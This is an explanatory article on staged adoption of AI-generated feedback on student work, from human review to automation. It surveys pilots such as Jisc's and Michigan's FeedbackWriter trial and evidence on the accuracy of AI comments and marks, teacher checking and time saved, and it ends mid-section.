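# How institutions introduce AI feedback on student work in stages, from human review to automation

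## What does it mean to introduce AI feedback in stages?

AI feedback means written comments on a student's work that an AI system produces, whether or not a person edits them afterwards. Most of these systems are large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A teacher supplies the assignment, the marking criteria and the student's text, and the model returns comments. Schools and universities want AI feedback because marking a set of exams can take an instructor several days. They also have reason to introduce it slowly, because a fluent comment can be wrong and the student reading it is often the person least able to tell.

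An institution that introduces AI feedback in stages first uses the system where its mistakes cannot reach students. It relaxes human checking only as evidence builds that the system works for the institution's students and assignments. *A Risk-Adaptive and Evidence-Constrained Framework for Generative AI Feedback in Programming Education* (Wang, 2026) proposes a short version of this process, in which instructors review the feedback first and the institution automates selectively after local validation, meaning tests on its own students and tasks.

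### Comments, marks and predictions

People often use "AI assessment" to refer to comments, marks and student risk estimates alike. A comment might read "your second paragraph asserts its conclusion without arguing for it". A mark is a number or letter, such as 14 out of 20. A student risk estimate is a predicted probability, say 70%, that a student will fail, stay stuck or drop out. Some software produces more than one of these at once. For example, *Beyond Unit Tests* (Hajizada, Ansari and Di Caro, 2026) describes a grading system built at Carnegie Mellon University in Qatar for notebooks, documents in which students mix code, charts and prose. For each question, the system returns a score, comments, a confidence level and a flag for human review.

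A teacher can use some of an AI tool's outputs and not others. The Straits Times' *New AI tool helps teachers mark geography essays* reports that Ghazali Abdul Wahab, an English teacher in Singapore, gives his students comments from Markly, a tool that the education ministry developed, but has chosen not to use the tool's grades.

Evidence about one kind of AI output, such as marks, is a poor guide to the quality of others, such as comments or predictions. An AI whose marks agree closely with teachers' marks may still write vague or false comments, and a model that predicts failure well may not explain why the student is failing. These outputs also differ in their consequences for students. The University of Minnesota distinguishes grading, which affects course results and therefore scholarships and admissions, from feedback, which coaches the student. It urges great caution about using AI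 in grading and is more open to using it to supplement an instructor's comments.

Teachers also distinguish formative from summative work. Students do formative work to learn, and it carries few or no points. Carnegie Mellon University's *What is the difference between formative and summative assessment?* gives the example of a research proposal submitted for early comments. Summative work, such as a midterm exam or final project, measures what a student has learned against a standard and counts towards a result. The two overlap a little, since a student can use a disappointing midterm to decide what to study next.

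For either kind of work, a teacher may mark against a rubric. Stanford Teaching Commons' *summative assessment and feedback* defines a rubric as a set of performance criteria, a rating scale, and indicators for each level on the scale. A geography rubric might include the criterion "use of evidence", with the top level reserved for essays that name a real place and give figures for it. With AI, the rubric is used both to instruct the model and to check its output. Jisc, a British body that supports technology in colleges and universities, ran year-long pilots of AI marking and feedback at 38 institutions. FE News' *New findings from Jisc highlight the benefits of a Collaborative Approach* reports that participants got more accurate and consistent output when they had written down their expectations explicitly from the outset.

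### The five stages

| Stage | Who sees the AI's output | Who can stop it | What evidence it produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing on past work | Staff who run the test | Nobody needs to: students already have their results | Agreement with old human marks and comments |
| Shadow use | Staff who run the test, but neither the student nor the teacher marking the work | Nobody needs to: the output goes nowhere | Agreement on current work; the number of cases that would need a person |
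| Review before release | The teacher, then the student | The teacher, every time | What teachers change or reject; how long review takes; how students respond |
| Selective automation | The student directly in most cases; a teacher first in the rest | A rule or score holds some cases back, and a teacher decides those | Error rates in the held cases, and in the released ones if someone samples them |
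| Monitored automation | The student directly; staff see a sample later | Nobody before release; staff can correct errors or switch the system off | Sample checks, complaints, changes over time |

Testing on past work is the easiest place to begin. Hajizada and colleagues ran their system over 171 archived submissions from nine lab assessments, without changing any student's result, and compared its total marks with those that teaching staff had given. The average gap ranged from about 4% of the available marks on one assessment to about 20% on another. This method is limited because last year's rubric and students may differ from this year's. The University of Minnesota also warns instructors not to upload old student work without its author's consent.

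Shadow use means running the AI on live work without using its output. The practice is more developed in medicine, where it is called silent evaluation. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* defines it as testing a system in its intended clinical setting without affecting patient care. In one evaluation of chest X-ray software, *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, radiologists could not see the AI's findings, so the findings could not sway a doctor or harm a patient. The evaluators used the results to configure the system. In an education example that concerns marks rather than comments, the New Zealand Qualifications Authority piloted a model that marks writing alongside human markers before using it live in May 2026, according to NZQA's *AI marking for Literacy Writing assessments*.

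Review before release produces weaker evidence about accuracy than shadow use does, even though a person looks at everything, because the teacher reads the AI's draft first instead of forming a judgment without seeing it. If she accepts 95% of the comments, they may be good, or she may have stopped reading them closely. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* makes the same point about doctors, noting that close agreement between users and a model may reflect appropriate reliance or overreliance. Review does provide evidence on practical matters that shadow use cannot, such as whether students find the comments useful.

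Selective and monitored automation differ in when a person reviews the feedback. In selective automation, a rule sends certain cases to a teacher before the student sees any feedback, a step called escalation. In monitored automation, all feedback goes directly to students, and staff review a sample afterward.

### One essay, five times

Suppose a student called Amira writes an essay on coastal defences. She argues that groynes, the low walls that trap sand on a beach, protect one stretch of coast, and adds in her fourth paragraph that they starve the next beach of sand. The AI praises her structure, then advises her to discuss the drawbacks of groynes, which she has already done. The University of Minnesota warns of this kind of error, where the AI claims that a student missed something that is in the essay.

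If the school is testing the AI on past work, the essay is one Amira wrote last year. A teacher comparing old essays with the new AI comments spots the mistake and adds it to a tally, and Amira never hears about it.

In shadow use, Amira hands in the essay this week. Her teacher writes comments without seeing the AI's, and a colleague later compares the two sets. The error goes into the tally, and Amira gets only her teacher's comments.

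When the teacher reviews the AI's feedback before release, she has to check it against the fourth paragraph of Amira's essay. If she does, she only needs to delete one false sentence. If this is her twenty-eighth essay of the evening and she skims, Amira receives the false comment with her teacher's authority behind it.

Under selective automation, the outcome depends on the escalation rule. Suppose the school releases any AI comment with a high confidence score, an estimate of how likely the comment is to be correct. If the score is low, Amira's essay goes to her teacher. But a wrong comment can have a high score, and Amira then receives it without her teacher reviewing it.

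Under monitored automation, Amira reads the comment that night. If staff check one essay in twenty at random, there is a 95% chance nobody checks hers. The school then learns of the error only if she complains. She may instead believe the comment and use her revision to repeat a point she had already made.

### Institutions that take another route

Few institutions go through the five stages in order. At Carnegie Mellon in Qatar, testing on past work overlapped with live use. Hajizada and colleagues' system graded four assessments in a course of 24 students in spring 2026, and instructors reviewed every score before release. One of the "archived" assessments came from that same term, so at least part of the archive test cannot have come before the live course.

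Different questions on the same exam can also be at different stages. In *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System*, AlGhamdi (2026) had an AI system mark 60 handwritten midterm papers from a computer graphics course in Saudi Arabia. He concluded that, with safeguards, it was ready to assist instructors on objective and short-answer questions, but not to replace their judgment on drawings or borderline cases.

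The University of Minnesota suggests something close to the reverse order for drafts. Students give a draft to an AI tool themselves and compare its comments with human comments on the same draft, so they see unreviewed AI output from the start. Carnegie Mellon University's *Generative AI for Grading & Feedback* is stricter and advises instructors to check and edit AI comments before sharing them.

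Some institutions and teachers intend to keep human review permanently instead of automating it later. The University of Minnesota treats human review of AI output as essential and describes AI as a supplement to the instructor's judgment. A high-school engineering teacher in *Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work* (2025) compares the tool to a new teaching assistant that gives quick first comments, while the teacher still reviews and makes the final grading decisions.

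*A Tripartite Feedback Framework for AI-Assisted Assessment of Complex Reports* (2026), a conceptual paper without trial data, gives conflicting advice on whether institutions can reduce human review. One of its "non-negotiable" principles requires assessors to review all AI output before students see it, even after a system has proved reliable. But its implementation advice recommends reviewing everything at first, then reviewing less often once systematic evaluation shows acceptable reliability, security and fairness. Both positions have defenders, but an institution has to choose between them because the first rules out the last two stages.

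### Two meanings of "risk"

In this field, "risk" can mean that the student will struggle or that the AI is wrong, and either risk can be high when the other is low. Amira is a strong writer at little risk of failing, but the AI's comment on her essay was false. A student close to dropping out may receive an accurate note about punctuation. If a school sent a teacher only the work of students at high risk of failing, it would have released Amira's comment without a teacher reading it.

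Both kinds of prediction can be judged by their precision and recall. Suppose 30 students in a year group of 100 will struggle, and a system raises alerts for 20 students, 12 of whom go on to struggle. Precision is the share of alerts that are correct, which here is 12 out of 20, or 60%. Recall is the share of struggling students whom the system finds, which is 12 out of 30, or 40%. Eight students get an alert they did not need, and 18 who needed one do not get it. Raising more alerts usually improves recall but lowers precision. Alerts for all 100 students would find every struggling student, but only 30% of the alerts would be correct.

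The same numbers can also describe a filter for bad comments. The system flags 20 comments, 12 of which are wrong, from a batch that contains 30 wrong comments. Under selective automation, the other 18 wrong comments go to students without a teacher reading them. For this use, low recall is usually a bigger concern than low precision, because it lets errors reach students rather than wasting a teacher's time.

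A system is well calibrated when its probabilities match actual outcomes. For example, of the students it gives an 80% chance of struggling, about 80% do struggle. Calibration alone does not make a system useful. If 30 of 100 students struggle, a system that gives every student a 30% chance is perfectly calibrated but does not identify any of them. Calibration starts to matter when a school sets a cut-off. A school might release comments with a confidence score of 90%, expecting one in ten to be wrong, but if comments with that score are right only 75% of the time, one in four will be wrong.

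### The case for stages, and how they go wrong

The main argument for introducing AI feedback in stages is that errors found early do less harm. The false comment about groynes takes up only a line in a spreadsheet at the first stage, but at the last stage it wastes a student's evening.

The other argument is that results from elsewhere are a poor guide to how a school's own system will perform. AlGhamdi cites a 2025 review by Emirtekin of 49 studies of AI marking. Agreement between AI and human markers ranged from 0.45 to 0.99 on quadratic weighted kappa, a measure that corrects for chance, penalises large differences most and reaches 1 when two markers agree perfectly. A school can't tell from this range whether its own system would be excellent or mediocre. The 4% to 20% spread that Hajizada and colleagues found came from lab assessments at a single university. Carnegie Mellon University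 therefore advises instructors to grade a sample by hand first and compare it with the AI's output, and to keep checking afterwards because suppliers update their tools.

Careful trials take money and time, however. Edexec's *Yorkshire School Trials AI to Mark Exams Amid Workload and Cost Concerns* reports that teachers' workload rose at Wensleydale School in northern England while they marked mock exams alongside an AI system. Each long answer also cost about 45p to process. Participants in the Jisc pilots found it hard to keep a person involved, though marking in parallel with the AI helped. Human checking is the expensive part of a trial, so it is the part a busy department is most tempted to drop early.

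A trial can also become permanent before its results are in. Kenney reports in *DfE invites bids from AI tutoring pilot partners* that England's education department planned to test AI tutoring tools from summer 2026 and make the successful ones available nationally the next year. These tools tutor pupils rather than comment on submitted work, and the plan allows for some to fail. Still, the department had a planned date for national release before the trials had shown whether the tools help pupils. Singapore's education ministry says it will assess the outcomes of its Markly pilot before deciding how and when to use the tool, although geography teachers in secondary schools and junior colleges can already use it.

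## On which work do institutions try AI feedback first, and why?

The usual advice to institutions is to begin with formative work, such as drafts and practice exercises. Jisc's *Formative First* (2026) calls this one of the strongest messages from its year-long pilot. A false comment on a draft does limited damage because the student can question it and no result depends on it. But the advice addresses some failures of AI feedback better than others, and it is much sounder for comments than for marks.

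### How AI feedback fails

The comment that told Amira to discuss the drawbacks of groynes was factually wrong, and anyone who opened her essay could prove it. Other failures are harder to spot. Suppose a student called Ben is solving an equation and drops a minus sign in his second line, so that everything after it is wrong. The AI may miss the slip and praise his working. It may tell him to check his working carefully, which is sound advice but doesn't tell him where to look. Or it may rewrite the second line for him and give the right answer without helping him understand why his own was wrong.

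A school that counts only false statements would record the praise as an error and pass the vague advice. It might rate the rewritten line as the best comment, because that line is accurate and specific. Giving the solution is a failure on a practice exercise, where students are meant to work it out themselves, but after an exam it serves as an answer key.

AI can also treat some groups of students worse than others. In 2024, researchers at the American testing organisation ETS compared GPT-4o's marks with human marks on about 13,000 school essays. GPT-4o was harsher than the human markers on average, and the gap was widest for Asian American students. The study covers marks from an older model, so it doesn't measure how often current models make errors in their comments. It does show why a school has to compare results across groups, because a mark that is slightly too low looks reasonable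 on any single essay.

### What recent tests found

Researchers have measured AI marks far more than AI comments. Two marks are easy to compare, but someone has to read the student's work to judge whether a comment on it is right and useful.

Libnanews' *IA and school correction* (2026) describes a study of maths answers that Hasan Fehmi Özdemir published in October. He compared the marks that three teachers and four tools (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Microsoft Copilot and DeepSeek) gave to answers from 196 students in Şırnak, Turkey. The tools had a rubric but no marked examples, and they matched the human marks exactly in only about three cases in ten. The other marks were not necessarily wrong, since teachers also disagree with each other. Some tools credited students with reasoning that was not in their answers. This finding matters most for feedback, because a comment based on that mistake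 would tell a student that they understand a step they never took.

GPT-4o came out in 2024 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 2025, so newer models may do better on the same answers. But more poor results on university essays were published in 2026. ai@cam's *AI in university assessment*, from a University of Cambridge project called OpRaise, compares AI and human marks on long written answers. The AI and the human marker agreed on the degree band, such as first class or upper second, between 35% and 63% of the time, depending on the university. Deborah Talmi, the psychologist who leads the project, told the University of Cambridge that relying heavily on even the best current models would make grades more alike, because the AI pulls marks towards the middle.

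William Kay of Cardiff University and his co-authors found the same bunching in 50 undergraduate bioscience essays, according to Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students' essays higher than humans*. They had two versions of ChatGPT mark the essays on seven criteria under four prompting conditions. ChatGPT tended to mark weak essays too high and strong essays too low. In one case its mark differed from the human marker's by 40 out of 100.

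Average marks can hide differences between a teacher's marking and an AI's. Suppose a teacher gives three essays 45, 60 and 75, and the AI gives them 55, 60 and 65. Both sets average 60, so a school that compares only averages would see perfect agreement, even though the weakest student would believe her essay is ten marks better than it is. Kay's team found that overall marks were fairly close on average, but marks on individual criteria differed considerably.

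These results matter particularly for formative work. Kay's team asked whether students could use ChatGPT to judge the standard of their own work, and the Cambridge researchers had a similar concern because many students already ask AI for feedback on their essays. If the AI overrates weak work, a mark on a draft will mislead the students who most need to know where they stand. An institution that starts with formative work therefore has good reason to release the AI's comments without its marks.

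The best direct test of comments is an experiment with 312 students, published on 30 October 2026, which Libnanews also describes. One group got AI comments on an argumentative text, another got a teacher's comments, and a third got no substantial feedback. Among the 287 students analysed, both groups that got comments wrote better revisions than the third. The AI and teacher groups did about equally well, within the margin the researchers had set for equivalence. Students reported more motivation after a teacher's comments, but knowing the source of the comments may explain some of the difference. The experiment covered one institution and one round of revision, and some comments could have been false even though the average improvement was equal. Still, it supports starting with drafts better than any comparison of marks does.

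### Why a draft is the easier place to start

Jisc argues for trying AI feedback on formative work first because students working on a draft want clear advice they can use in the next version. On summative work, the mark matters most and the comments mainly explain or justify it, so a visibly wrong comment also casts doubt on the mark. Speed also matters more on a draft, because advice can change what the student hands in if it arrives the next day, but often not if it arrives weeks later.

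Several institutions in the pilot noticed that an AI system could give slightly different output when run more than once on the same piece of work. Jisc replies that teachers differ too, and that many institutions already use moderation, in which colleagues check each other's marking, to smooth out such differences. This is a fair reply for drafts. If one run comments on Ben's minus sign and another on his layout, he has lost little as long as both comments are true. The reply is weaker for marks that count, because two students with equally good answers could get different results unless a moderator noticed.

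Several institutions told Jisc that students accepted AI more readily as a "learning companion" than as an automated assessor. Some institutions used the time they saved to set extra practice exercises before the summative assessment.

Formative work still carries risk, as Jisc acknowledges. A student who picks up a wrong rule from a comment in October may apply it in an exam in June, and by then nobody will trace the mistake back to the comment. Jisc therefore wants human oversight of formative feedback too.

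Tom Moule, the senior AI specialist who runs the pilot at Jisc, is more cautious about summative work. In *AI marking trial 'not looking to replace humans'* (Times Higher Education, March 2026), he says a role for AI in such work is "a long way off". He was talking about universities and colleges, though, and New Zealand's exam authority put AI marking into live use two months later.

### The Jisc pilot

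Jisc scheduled the pilot for September 2025 to August 2026, according to *Jisc's pilot reflections favour formative uses of AI feedback* (2026), a blog post from Student Voice AI, a company that analyses student surveys. An early Jisc post, *AI in Marking and Feedback Pilot*, lists 14 colleges and 21 universities, and the total later reached 38 institutions. Some staff used the education products Graide, Keath and TeacherMatic. Others used general assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot, which they set up with standing instructions for a particular job.

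Jisc imposed few rules, but it did require a person to oversee any AI marking or commenting on students' work. Institutions could decide whether to use the tools on live assignments or on past submissions. They weighed the workload, the approvals they would need and how far they could trust the findings.

The pilot is better evidence of the problems staff met than of the size of any benefit. *Insights from the AI in Marking and Feedback Pilot* (Jisc, 2026) draws on community sessions, feedback forms and one-to-one contacts, and TeacherMatic (2026), one of the suppliers, says the pilot was not a controlled experiment. Hilary Reid of Ayrshire College told FE News that taking part gave teaching staff the permission and confidence to explore AI, and that the college's use of TeacherMatic rose hugely. Her account suggests that some staff had been waiting for permission, but the rise in use does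 not show that feedback improved.

Jisc's *The Practicalities of Keeping the Human in the Loop* reports that explicit rubrics helped, while vague or ambiguous criteria led to confused and unhelpful comments. On marks, Kay's team suggests that a model may struggle to tell "good" from "excellent", and that rubrics should describe each level in distinct, objective terms. For example, a model can check whether a student "compares two explanations and says why one is better" more easily than it can judge "excellent analysis". Writing these descriptions adds to the set-up and training that participants already said took effort.

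Institutions had to tell students that they were part of the trial and that AI was marking their work. Some let students opt out, while others asked them to opt in. As their legal basis for processing students' data, some institutions relied on consent and others on "legitimate interest", a ground in data protection law that does not require consent. Participants found all this difficult to explain to staff and students, so they put together a student communication pack.

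Some students raised concerns about trust, ethics and the role of automation in education and wider society. Others responded well, particularly when their institution assured them that human oversight remained central to marking. One academic told Times Higher Education that the software could have serious implications for staffing and could devalue marking as a core part of the job. Moule said the trial was not about replacing anyone, and that students' responses so far showed how much they valued feedback from academics.

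An institution can honestly give students that assurance only if someone is really checking. This was one of the hardest parts of the pilot.

### Dual marking, and how Graide differs

Jisc describes two ways a teacher's checking can fail. The AI's draft may influence her judgment because it looks like a complete evaluation of the work, or she may skim the essay and the feedback and click "next". Both are examples of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking.

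Some participants dealt with this through dual marking, which changes the order in which the teacher sees things:

1. The teacher reads the student's work and makes notes on it before seeing the AI's feedback.
2. She then reads the AI's first draft, which assesses the work against the marking criteria.
3. She compares the draft with her notes and writes down what she would change.
4. The AI uses her notes on the work and on the draft to write a second draft.

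She still has to read the second draft, because Moule says a person should always review the feedback. TeacherMatic's features allow this sequence, and staff can also build custom assistants around it.

Suppose a teacher is reviewing a chemistry report. She notes that the method is clear but that the conclusion claims more than three readings can support. She then reads the AI's draft feedback, which describes the conclusion as well supported. If she had read the draft first, she might have agreed with it. Because she has already written her own note, she sees the conflict and corrects the draft. The AI may also have caught something she missed, such as a table column with no units.

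Jisc wants teachers to save time by limiting their notes to the overall effectiveness of the work and a few features that stand out. The AI goes through the criteria and writes the detailed feedback. This guards against AI errors in the main judgment better than in the details. If the AI wrongly reports that a graph has no label, the teacher's notes may contain nothing to contradict it, and she'll catch the mistake only by looking at the graph.

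Dual marking also records what the teacher thought before the AI could influence her. Student Voice AI suggests that institutions keep the teacher's first notes, her edits to the AI's draft and the final feedback together. A department could then count how often the AI's draft conflicted with the teacher's initial judgment.

According to Jisc, Graide looks for patterns linking features of students' work to comments the teacher has already written, and recommends those comments for similar work, without using a large language model. If a teacher has written "change the sign when you move a term across" on several algebra scripts, Graide can suggest the same comment when a later script contains a similar slip, and the teacher decides whether it fits. Jisc compares the teacher to a master checking an apprentice's work. The comments come from someone who knows the subject and the class, but Graide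 can still match them to the wrong script. It can also repeat the teacher's mistakes, and it is of little use until the teacher has commented on enough work.

Times Higher Education instead describes Graide as producing feedback and marks from rubrics and example essays. Jisc ran the pilot, so its account is probably the better guide to how participants used the tool. An institution considering Graide should still ask the supplier which description fits the current version, because checking a reused comment differs from checking a newly written one.

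### Does checking use up the time saved?

Institutions in the pilot wanted AI to reduce workload, which means trusting it with part of the job. Jisc asks what purpose AI serves if a teacher still puts real effort into reviewing both the student's work and the AI's comments. Moule said in March that every addition to oversight reduces the time saved. By May, Times Higher Education was reporting in *Retaining human oversight of AI marking 'complex', trial finds* (2026) that the tools might save academics no time in the long run.

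If a teacher still reads the work herself, AI feedback saves her the most time on work that is quick to read but slow to comment on, such as a short lab report that needs detailed corrections. Suppose she spends ten minutes reading an essay and five minutes writing comments. If the AI writes the comments and she still reads the essay, she saves less than five minutes, because she also has to check what it wrote. If she skips the essay, she can save nearly all fifteen minutes, but she can no longer tell whether the comments are true.

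Jisc published a report on the pilot's evidence on 3 November 2026. According to Student Voice AI's summary, the strongest uses were limited tasks, such as expanding a teacher's notes and structuring feedback, with the teacher still making the judgments. These uses save writing time and leave the reading to the teacher, so they fit the calculation well. Neither the summary nor Jisc's post on human oversight gives a figure for the hours saved.

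Queen Mary University of London, which also took part in the Jisc pilot, reported timings from a separate project. *Delivering rubric aligned real time feedback with EduMark AI* describes how its staff and students built a tool for exams, lab reports, problem-solving tasks and essays. They also compared how accurately ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot could grade work and follow a teacher's rubric. The trial was a form of shadow use, with the AI and educators assessing the same anonymised submissions at the same time. Students rated the feedback for clarity, fairness and usefulness. *EduMark AI* reports that 40 lab reports took about 230 minutes with the AI and 610 minutes by hand.

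That works out at just under six minutes a report instead of just over fifteen. The figures come from the tool's developers and concern lab reports, for which the calculation above predicts a large saving. They also mean little unless we know how much checking the 230 minutes include. EduMark AI lets an educator approve, amend or add to the feedback before release. A department that spent ten minutes a report on this review, on top of the 230-minute total, would have lost the whole saving.

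Elsewhere the evidence is mixed. Workload rose in the Wensleydale School trial. *AI use 'cuts teacher workload but not hours worked'* (Kenney, 2026) reports a survey in which half of teachers said that AI had cut their workload, but only a third said it had reduced their hours. One in ten said it had increased their workload. The survey asked about AI in general, so the results for marking may be better or worse. FE News' *Digital Assessment* reports that more than 60% of exam boards and other awarding organisations treat AI-assisted marking as a priority for investment, but it lists as an open research question whether AI makes assessment more efficient once human review is included.

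Moule told Times Higher Education that AI may not save time, but that it lets academics "do more with the same", giving students richer, more detailed and more timely feedback for no extra effort. If he is right, an institution could check everything thoroughly, save no time and still benefit.

The weakest part of this is the claim that AI feedback is richer. It is longer. In the Cambridge study, it was three to eight times as long as the feedback used for comparison. But longer comments did not clearly help students more. In the October experiment, students who got AI comments improved about as much as those who got a teacher's, but felt less motivated. In an older study with GPT-4, which Libnanews also describes, 271 political science students in the United States found human comments slightly more useful. Longer feedback also gives a teacher more statements to verify, which adds to her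 work unless she stops checking some of them.

Naomi Winstone, a professor of educational psychology at the University of Surrey, objects to the aim itself. Times Higher Education's *Academics risk 'losing craft of feedback' if outsourced to AI* reports that she and her co-authors argue that tools which merely generate comments turn feedback from a process into a product. In their view, feedback works when a student acts on it, and a longer list of comments may not make that more likely. The October experiment partly addresses this objection, since the students revised their texts and improved them. But it followed them through only one revision, so it doesn't show whether they wrote a better essay the next time.

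Moule's point about timing is stronger. Both groups that received comments in that experiment did better than the group that received no substantial feedback, so AI comments helped most when the alternative was nothing. Many drafts and practice exercises would otherwise get no comments, because no teacher has time to write them. The institutions in the Jisc pilot that set extra exercises were therefore using AI where it could add the most, but they were also creating more feedback for someone to check. If a teacher goes from commenting on one essay a term to checking AI comments on three drafts, her workload rises by half even if each draft takes half as long as the essay did.

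## How do instructors review AI feedback before students receive it?

How long checking takes depends partly on how the tool is set up for review. Teachers can edit each draft comment beside the student's work, approve a whole class's comments from one screen, or write a rule that software applies to every comment. Approving in batches and writing rules let teachers get through more feedback, but they look less closely at each student's work.

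### Three forms of review

*Understanding Teacher Revisions of Large Language Model-Generated Feedback* (Borchers, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2026) describes Tutoria, a platform for commenting on short written answers. The teacher first tags an answer as correct, partly correct or incorrect. The AI uses her tag to draft a comment, which she can send, edit or rewrite. *AICoFe* (2026) describes a system that gives the teacher drafts from three language models. She builds the final comment by picking sentences from them, which gives her more choice but also more to read.

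AI drafts can also affect whether students get comments at all. *AI Assistance for Discretionary Work* (Mahinpei, Dean and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in a Princeton machine learning course where written feedback was optional. Eleven teaching assistants graded answers from 88 students and, after grading, saw AI-drafted feedback for a random selection of the answers. They gave feedback 10.8 percentage points more often when they had a draft, but spent about ten seconds longer on the feedback stage for those answers.

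A dashboard shows the teacher many drafts of AI feedback together and lets her send them all at once. Edutopia reports that a representative of CoGrader, an AI grading tool, regularly urges teachers to read the comments carefully instead of clicking "approve" and moving on. In *SPHERE*, Tang, He and Wong (2024) tested a dashboard for coding exercises that directs instructors to the most serious student problems and gives them visual aids for checking the drafts. In a study with 20 participants, those who used it produced more high-quality feedback than those who used a simpler system, and spent no more time reviewing.

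With rules, the teacher decides once, before the AI drafts anything. She might write "never give the full solution," for example. But she has to foresee the problems, and many become obvious only when she reads a bad comment.

What a review process allows teachers to do may differ from what they actually do. In *ValiAssist*, Tang, Abulikemu and colleagues (2026) watched ten people with teaching experience review AI comments on beginners' Python programs, with the code and comment side by side on the screen. In 58% of 178 decisions, the reviewer moved back and forth between the two. In 12%, the reviewer worked through the code first and then judged the comment. In the remaining 30%, the reviewer dealt with the comment without clicking on or selecting anything in the student's code. The researchers didn't track eye movements, so some of those reviewers may still have read the code. Every reviewer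 used more than one approach during the session.

### The FeedbackWriter trial

*AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (Lu, Ju and colleagues, 2026) reports the fullest test of editing each draft, a trial of a tool called FeedbackWriter in an introductory economics course at the University of Michigan. The trial mainly concerned written feedback, but the AI also judged whether each essay met each rubric item, and teaching assistants used those judgments when they set scores.

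The team had first looked at where the AI went wrong. *Exploring LLM-Generated Feedback for Economics Essays* (Lu, Mahesh and colleagues, 2025) reports that in autumn 2024, five teaching assistants marked essays as usual and then compared their comments with the AI's in 20 one-hour sessions. The AI often misjudged specialised terms that the rubric didn't define, such as the difference between "demand" and "quantity demanded". It also marked students wrong when they had the right idea but not the rubric's wording. The team therefore rewrote vague rubric items before the trial. For example, they replaced "Perform a thorough welfare analysis" with an instruction to explain why a particular loss to society exists and to mention that it is large.

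FeedbackWriter shows the essay on the left of the screen and a box for each rubric item on the right. For each item, GPT-4o does three things:

1. It highlights the sentences in the essay that bear on the item.
2. It judges whether the essay meets the item, and the assistant can reverse this judgment by clicking a checkbox.
3. It drafts a comment, which is praise if the essay meets the item and otherwise a question or hint that doesn't give away the answer.

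The teaching assistant sees the AI's draft next to a stock comment that instructors wrote in earlier terms. The box for the final comment starts empty, so the student gets no comment until the assistant inserts one of these suggestions or writes her own. If the software filled the box in advance, the AI's comment would go to the student even if the assistant did nothing.

The trial ran from January to April 2025 with 354 students and 11 teaching assistants, each assistant responsible for one section of the course. For each of two essays, students submitted a draft, received feedback and handed in a revision. On the first essay, the researchers randomly assigned some assistants and their sections to FeedbackWriter. The rest used a tool that looked the same and had the same rubric and stock comments but no AI. The groups switched tools for the second essay, so every assistant worked both with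 and without AI.

Students revised better when their assistant had AI suggestions, with a reported effect of d = 0.50. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which describes how widely scores typically spread around the average. For example, if essay scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a d of 0.5 means that one group averaged 5 points more than the other. The middle student in the higher-scoring group would then rank at about the 70th percentile of the other group.

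The d of 0.50 makes the result sound larger than it looks in the scores. After the researchers adjusted for the first draft and for differences between students and between assistants, the AI group's revisions scored 5 percentage points higher, or about two more rubric items met. Final scores had a standard deviation of 17 points, so the d presumably compares those 5 points with the smaller spread left after the adjustments. Before these adjustments, average essay scores rose from 47% to 69% with AI suggestions and from 50% to 67% without them.

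GPT-4o also scored the drafts and revisions, using the same procedure it used to judge the rubric items for feedback. Lu and colleagues chose it because the assistants' marks varied too much, and an expert who checked 60 essays agreed with about 85% of its item-by-item judgments. But if GPT-4o misread a rubric item, its comment could steer a student towards the misreading, and its score would then reward the student for following the comment. The assistants could correct such mistakes in the feedback but not in the scores.

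### What the assistants changed, and what students gained

The assistants kept 88.7% of the AI's judgments on rubric items and reversed 11.3%, or nearly three per essay. Michigan Engineering's *AI helps instructors give better feedback but can’t replace them* describes the kept judgments as agreement. That may be too strong, since an assistant had to click to reverse a judgment but could keep one without doing anything.

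Assistants made 4.7 reversals per first draft on the first essay, but only 0.7 on the second. The researchers attribute the drop to a clearer rubric for the second essay. They may be right, but the groups had switched by then, so a different set of assistants was reviewing the AI's output, and some of them may have been less inclined to overrule it.

The 88.7% refers to judgments, not comments. About half of the 6,121 comments that the assistants wrote with FeedbackWriter began as AI drafts, and another 22% as stock comments. The assistants edited about 18% of the AI drafts and stock comments they inserted.

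Many of these edits made comments easier to act on. The assistants pointed to the place in the essay that needed work, or added a hint when the AI's question was too indirect. One student wrote that almond milk and oat milk were "substitutes", but the rubric required "substitutes in consumption". The AI's general question could have left the student thinking the point was already covered, so the assistant added, "What kind of substitutes are they?" When a student had misunderstood a whole concept, assistants replaced several small comments with a single broader one. They also cut explanations and praise to keep the feedback short.

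Assistants found it easier to correct the AI when it was too strict. When it marked a point as missing, they could look for that point in the essay, but nothing prompted them to look again when it wrongly accepted one. One assistant said she might skip over an item that the AI had marked as good. The false comment about groynes on Amira's essay was too strict, so a reviewer can catch it by checking the fourth paragraph.

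Review took about as long with AI suggestions as without them, but students received more feedback, an average of 286 words per essay with the suggestions and 157 without. The gain in revision quality may therefore come partly from the amount of feedback rather than from anything distinctive about an AI draft.

Lu and colleagues found no sign that students who received AI-mediated feedback learned more beyond the revision. The day after the final draft was due, students could take an extra-credit quiz on the same economics. They averaged 59% after AI-mediated feedback and 56% after human-only feedback, but the difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for other factors. These included the quality of the final draft, so the adjustment could have hidden learning that came from writing a better revision. But a draft that scored 5 points higher predicted less than half a point more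 on the quiz, so the adjustment can have hidden little of that learning. The researchers suggest that one revision gives a student too little practice with each idea to produce a measurable gain.

The trial's biggest gap is that no group received unreviewed AI feedback. It compares AI-mediated feedback with human-only feedback, so it doesn't show what the assistants' checking added. Unreviewed drafts might have led to equally good revisions at much lower cost, or they might have misled enough students to produce worse revisions than the human comments did. Lu and colleagues reasonably cite the reversed judgments as a reason to expect trouble, but they don't know how many would have harmed a revision. They acknowledge the gap and call for a direct comparison. Michigan Engineering's headline that AI can't replace instructors therefore goes further than the evidence.

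### Turning a correction into a rule

If the AI in FeedbackWriter gives away the solution in its comments to forty students, the instructor has to make the same correction forty times. ValiAssist, which Tang and colleagues built at Virginia Tech, turns the instructor's first correction into a rule for the remaining comments.

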